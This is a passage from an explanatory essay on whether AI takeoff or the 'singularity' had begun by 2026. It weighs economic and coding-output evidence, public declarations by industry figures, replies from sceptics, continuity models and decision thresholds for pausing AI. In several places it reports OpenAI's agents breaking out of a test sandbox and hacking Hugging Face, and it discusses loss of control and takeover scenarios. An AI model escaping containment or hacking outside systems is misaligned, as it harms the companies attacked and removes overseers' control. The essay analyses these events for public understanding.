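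These prices could give earlier warning than GDP, and Lifland and colleagues already use revenue as one way to forecast when AI will automate coding. But neither prices nor revenue can fully replace evidence from inside the laboratories. A company that kept its best model for its own research would earn nothing from it directly, and if it owned its chips, its demand for computing power might not affect the rental price much.

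### More code, but few more releases

Software is where AI should affect output first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. The gains were huge for lines of code and much smaller for finished software:

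| What developers produced | Output with all the AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity rose by 180% (a factor of 2.8), but releases rose by only 30% (a factor of 1.3). In a takeoff, releases would rise roughly as fast as coding activity, and people would use the new software.

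Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. If the elasticity were 0, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human work. If it were 1, the two would combine as in Kwa's formula for uplift. At 0.25, with equal weight on the two inputs, doubling the amount of code would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

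The study also covered four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study could measure quality only indirectly and left out software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of the benefit.

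These findings are better evidence about the economy than about AI companies. A company that finds a better way to train its models can start using it as soon as the tests are done, without waiting for millions of customers to discover it. This is one reason why research could accelerate long before most other work did.

### Whether to wait for output

There are good reasons to wait for economic output to rise before declaring a takeoff. Nadella, whose own company sells AI, has pointed out that AI companies gain from announcing milestones. Most people care whether AI cures diseases or takes their jobs, not how fast a laboratory improves its next model. AI research might also speed up inside a laboratory but run out of easy improvements before it changed anything else. On this view, faster AI research may cause a takeoff but doesn't count as one.

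Kokotajlo replies that the decisive event is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how things turn out. He thinks it could come before or after growth accelerates, but probably before. Others who expect a fast takeoff compare it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago. The reactor reached the stage of almost sustaining a chain reaction only an hour or so before it sustained one. Similarly, somewhat weaker AI will certainly exist before superintelligence, but perhaps not for long enough to double the economy.

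The figures for 2026 make Christiano's slow takeoff unlikely before 2030. With 3.1% growth in 2026, output would have to grow by about 25% in each of the following three years to double by the end of 2029. If growth in 2027 is 3.4%, as the IMF expects, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy before 2030 is predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Christiano now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year.

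Kokotajlo has the better argument about deciding when to act. If AI kept improving at twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a government that waited for the economy to double in four years would wait through what used to be eight years of AI progress. Growth is a much better test of whether AI has already transformed society, which in 2026 it clearly had not. But ordinary growth is poor evidence that research isn't accelerating, because adoption is so slow that output would look much the same either way.

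## Whether there is one point to cross, and who says it has been crossed

Several prominent people said in 2026 that the singularity had begun, though the world economy showed no sign of a takeoff that year. "Singularity" usually refers to a time when machines more capable than people drive progress so fast that nobody can predict what follows. These people meant different things by the word, and some never defined it.

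### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk was the first to say the point had been crossed. In a podcast that LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January, he said that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called a point of no return, like the event horizon of a black hole. He argued that better algorithms, chips and data were making AI grow exponentially. His company xAI had just raised $20 billion. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that in February Musk saw the beginning of the singularity in a website where AI agents talked to one another. In July he repeated the claim after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. In late November he replied "Yes" when somebody posted a chart of solved mathematics problems and asked whether the singularity had arrived.

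Electrek (2026) notes that he had predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. It is hard to think of news that would have made him say no, and a declaration is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it whatever the news.

Sam Altman said in 2025 that the takeoff had started. He later said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast that Asia Times dates to 25 July. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman recalled discussing superintelligence with colleagues over lunch a decade earlier, without expecting to see it. His recollection describes how much had changed for him, but it doesn't give anyone else a way to check his claim.

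The computer scientist Scott Aaronson followed on 15 September, with an argument discussed more fully below. On 17 October Jack Clark of Anthropic told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that "The singularity is here." He pointed to AI's results in mathematics, biology and robotics, and to a broad academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score had risen from 8% to 67.7% in under two years. He also said that physicists who had written a set of unpublished problems marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found the errors in their own calculations. Clark thinks science at this level takes creativity, so an AI that is good at it will probably be good at AI research too.

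Clark's best-known statement, "The singularity which has already begun", spread online in November. It comes from *Import AI 482*, an issue of his newsletter, where it appears in a list of things that inspired a short story. The story is set in 2033, when people have to understand each machine invention before the machines may use it. Clark gives his reasons in the October lecture.

Clark, in *Import AI 480*, also defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the advances. Mathematics came close to this in November, when mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone could read the proof. A singularity in this sense doesn't require acceleration, because discoveries could outpace understanding even at a steady rate. It is also consistent with his forecast in May that no AI would build its own successor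 in 2026.

### Those who said no, or not yet

In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported the claims but added that the industry had not reached full recursive self-improvement, because people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computers that train the largest models. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which is consistent with this because AI can speed up research a great deal while people still run it.

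One researcher at the start-up Mirendil, working with AI, trained a respectable coding model in three and a half months for less than $10 million of computing. Clark estimates that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. Even Mirendil, which hopes to sell the automation of AI research, said that it had not reached fully autonomous self-improvement, though it was closer than ever.

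Demis Hassabis said that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought was a safer claim than Musk's and Altman's. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus objects that neither had defined the singularity, then checks several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, accepted that OpenAI's agents had crossed a boundary when they broke out of their test. But the agents were still trying to complete a task people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

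These people disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest:

| Meaning of "singularity" | Who uses or cites it | Had it happened by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| People merge with AI | The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects it around 2045 | No |
| AI far surpasses every person at every intellectual task | I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, cited by Marcus | No |
| AI escapes control, sets its own goals and sustains itself | Jackson | No, although agents had escaped from tests |
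| Machines begin to speed up their own development | Axios | Probably, but with people still in charge |
| Discoveries outrun human understanding | Clark | Partly, in mathematics |
| The warning signs that sceptics once named have appeared | Aaronson | Largely |

Marcus also argues that people can still switch AI off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He is right that people can switch off any particular system. But shutting down the whole industry would require competing companies and governments to agree, so being able to switch off one system doesn't show that anyone could shut down all of them.

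### Aaronson's argument

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that twenty years earlier, he and most other computer scientists dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world in their lifetimes. They found it especially implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They expected to see signs first. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Clay Millennium Problems, a list of seven with a $1 million prize for each. They thought the time to panic would be when these signs appeared.

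By September 2026, agents had broken out of a test and hacked a company, and OpenAI had announced a solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Clay Millennium Prize problems. Aaronson describes his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated with the news. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, and that they will worry when it does something else.

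His test is whether his younger self, shown the news of the past few weeks twenty years ago, would have agreed that it looked like the start of a singularity. If so, he has to accept that conclusion now. He thinks the singularity has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". For example, he still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

This argument's strength is that sceptics chose the signs long before anyone could train a model to produce them. It also got stronger after he made it. The Navier–Stokes solution covers only a fluid pushed by an outside force, and it built on an approach two mathematicians had developed, but the Riemann hypothesis, also on the Clay list, was settled two months later with no such restriction.

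The argument relies on Aaronson's memory of a general attitude, so nobody can check who named which sign or whether the same people later asked for new ones. Sceptics may also have had different criteria from the start. If one was waiting for a famous proof and another for an AI that could run a laboratory, sceptics as a group would seem to keep changing their criterion even if neither person changed theirs.

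The signs are also only indirectly linked to takeoff. A scientist in 2006 would probably have assumed that a machine able to solve a Clay problem could do almost any other intellectual job. That scientist would have been puzzled to learn that in 2026 economic growth was still ordinary and staff at AI companies still chose the experiments. Aaronson has a very good case that people who dismissed AI twenty years ago should have changed their minds by now. His case that a takeoff had started is weaker, because it relies on what those people would have inferred from the signs, and they could have been wrong.

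### When it is fair to change a criterion

Aaronson gives an example of evasion. A sceptic says that AI will never escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. After an AI escapes, the sceptic claims that nobody ever denied it could, and names a new test. The sceptic has changed the test only because AI met the old one, not because of anything learned about whether escapes matter.

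The chart that Musk endorsed shows why a criterion sometimes has to change. It counted 333 open mathematics problems as solved since 1880, 149 of them in 2026, according to *AI奇点已经到来？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The AI researcher François Chollet called the video of the chart absurd. The chart implied that nearly half of all mathematical progress since 1880 came in a single year. People also created set theory, category theory, information theory and much of modern statistics in that period, but the chart barely counted that work. Chollet says he is very optimistic about automated theorem proving, so he was not trying to play down what AI had done.

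His objection is fair because it would have been just as valid before AI solved anything. Nobody would have ranked the mathematicians of 1930 only by how many listed problems they had settled. The sceptic in the sandbox case has no comparable reason for objecting, since an escape was supposed to be alarming no matter who predicted it.

It also helps if critics say what would convince them next, and then keep to it. Marcus does this better than many of the people Aaronson has in mind. Early in 2025 he made a bet on ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. In the summer of 2026 he was still using the same list, and counted at most two that AI had achieved. The list measures general ability rather than takeoff, but he can't change it without people noticing.

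His response to the Hugging Face hack is harder to classify. He says that someone at OpenAI launched it as a drill and that the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. These are good reasons to think the hack was less dangerous than it sounded. They would look like evasion only if he dismissed a later escape that got past all of those safeguards.

### Continuous improvement and sudden change

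The dispute assumes that there is a point to cross, and Marcus doubts that there will be "a single magic moment". Several researchers who expect far more from AI than he does share this doubt. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat intelligence as a continuum. They use the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, but it defines a long scale on which human level is one position with no special significance.

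Real AI systems are also better at some tasks than others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI that matches a typical person at most mental tasks to be superhuman at many of them already. If they are right, AI would overtake people at one skill after another over a long period, and there would be no single day on which it drew level with them.

They think human-level AI may be more likely to bring a series of transformative changes, through breakthroughs in different fields, than one great change. They think progress could still be fast. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They can't rule out that AI's work on AI will make progress faster than exponential, and they warn that early measurements may not show whether this will happen.

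Even if there is an exact threshold, AI might cross it without anyone noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop with a reproduction number, like the one that describes whether an epidemic grows. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.99 further improvements of the same size in the next round. After ten rounds, the total, including the initial improvement, is about 10.5. If each improvement leads to 1.01 more instead, the total is about 11.6. These totals are close, but if the processes continued forever, the first would level off at 100 and the second would grow without limit. According to the paper, even a loop above the threshold need not produce an obvious takeoff.

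The steps of AI research don't become automatic on the same day either, but a gradual handover can still end in a sudden speedup. Suppose a project has six steps that each take a person a week, and AI does each step in a tenth of the time. As AI takes over the steps one by one, the project becomes 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5, 4 and finally 10 times as fast. Every handover saves the same amount of time, but the last one increases the pace most. If choosing goals and validating results are the last steps to be automated, as Axios' description suggests, research could speed up most just after a long period in which each change seemed modest.

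Superintelligence might be just as hard to recognise. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-organised experts working on one problem for ten years. Testing this directly would require employing that many experts for a decade. They add that people who gave such a system only everyday tasks might never discover that it was superintelligent.

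### Why a line can still be useful

A gradual process can become irreversible. Suppose a company hands a few more decisions to AI every month, and the people who used to make those decisions leave. After three months, it could go back to the old arrangement within a week. After three years, it might have nobody left who understood how the work was done, and its competitors would be moving too fast for it to stop and retrain people. No single month would have made the change permanent, but a manager who wanted to be able to go back would have had to act early.

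Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about recursive self-improvement. He accepts that it won't begin at a fixed time, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and good reason to expect further acceleration. He says the same of the point of no return, which Kokotajlo also considers the decisive event.

That point may come without a disaster. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that people could permanently lose control even if they and AI coexisted peacefully. In that case, a threshold based on visible harm would never be crossed, even after people had lost control completely.

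Musk's comparison with an event horizon implies that we have already passed the point of no return. Clark's singularity isn't such a point, although the title of his lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", suggests it is. Near the end he called for serious rules for AI companies and for developing AI slowly and deliberately, which makes sense only if people can still choose.

The best place for a line is some way before the process becomes irreversible, to leave time to build safeguards. Anthropic's threshold allows for this by counting expected as well as observed acceleration. The line doesn't have to match any natural break, just as a country needs a voting age even though people mature gradually and at different ages.

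### Declaring too early and too late

Anyone who sets a threshold risks raising a false alarm or missing a real crossing. A false alarm may lead to a needless pause, which would delay new medicines and other benefits of AI. It also makes people less likely to believe the next warning, as Electrek's response to Musk shows. A missed crossing leaves companies and governments without time to prepare, and if people lose control of AI for good, they can't correct the mistake.

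How sure someone should be before acting depends on how bad they think each mistake would be. If a false alarm costs F and a missed alarm costs M, acting is better when the probability that the alarm is true is greater than:

F / (F + M)

Suppose two people both see a 30% chance that AI research is about to become impossible to control, and must decide whether to support a pause. One thinks failing to pause when necessary would be nine times as bad as pausing needlessly. She should support a pause if the chance is above 10%, so she supports this one. The other thinks pausing needlessly would be three times as bad as failing to pause when necessary, perhaps because a hostile country would take the lead. He should support a pause only if the chance is above 75%, so he opposes it. They disagree because they weigh the two mistakes differently, not because they read the evidence differently, although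 more evidence might eventually lead them to the same decision.

The formula also gives different thresholds for different responses. Requiring companies to report how fast their research is going does little harm if the alarm is false. If missing a real takeoff would be 99 times as bad as requiring the reports needlessly, the requirement is worth having once the probability of a takeoff reaches 1%. A ban with prison sentences needs much stronger evidence. Someone can therefore consistently support compulsory reporting now and think it is too early for a ban.

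Two people who agree about the downsides and the present evidence could still set the line in different places because they expect progress at different speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gradual view, on which each advance reaches the public and has visible effects before the next major one. People who hold this view can wait for another sign. On the rapid view, automated research fits years of progress into months or weeks, so the next clear sign might come too late to be useful.

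Mowshowitz advises preparing for both mistakes. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. For example, an emergency pause with no plan for what comes next would fail in the second way if public support ran out after a year.

Saying only that the singularity has begun mixes a judgement about the evidence with a judgement about what to do. Musk and Altman would have been easier to argue with if they had defined the event, given its probability, and named the action that probability justified. Marcus could have answered in the same terms, and readers could then have seen whether the three disagreed about AI, about how harmful a mistake would be, or only about what "singularity" means.
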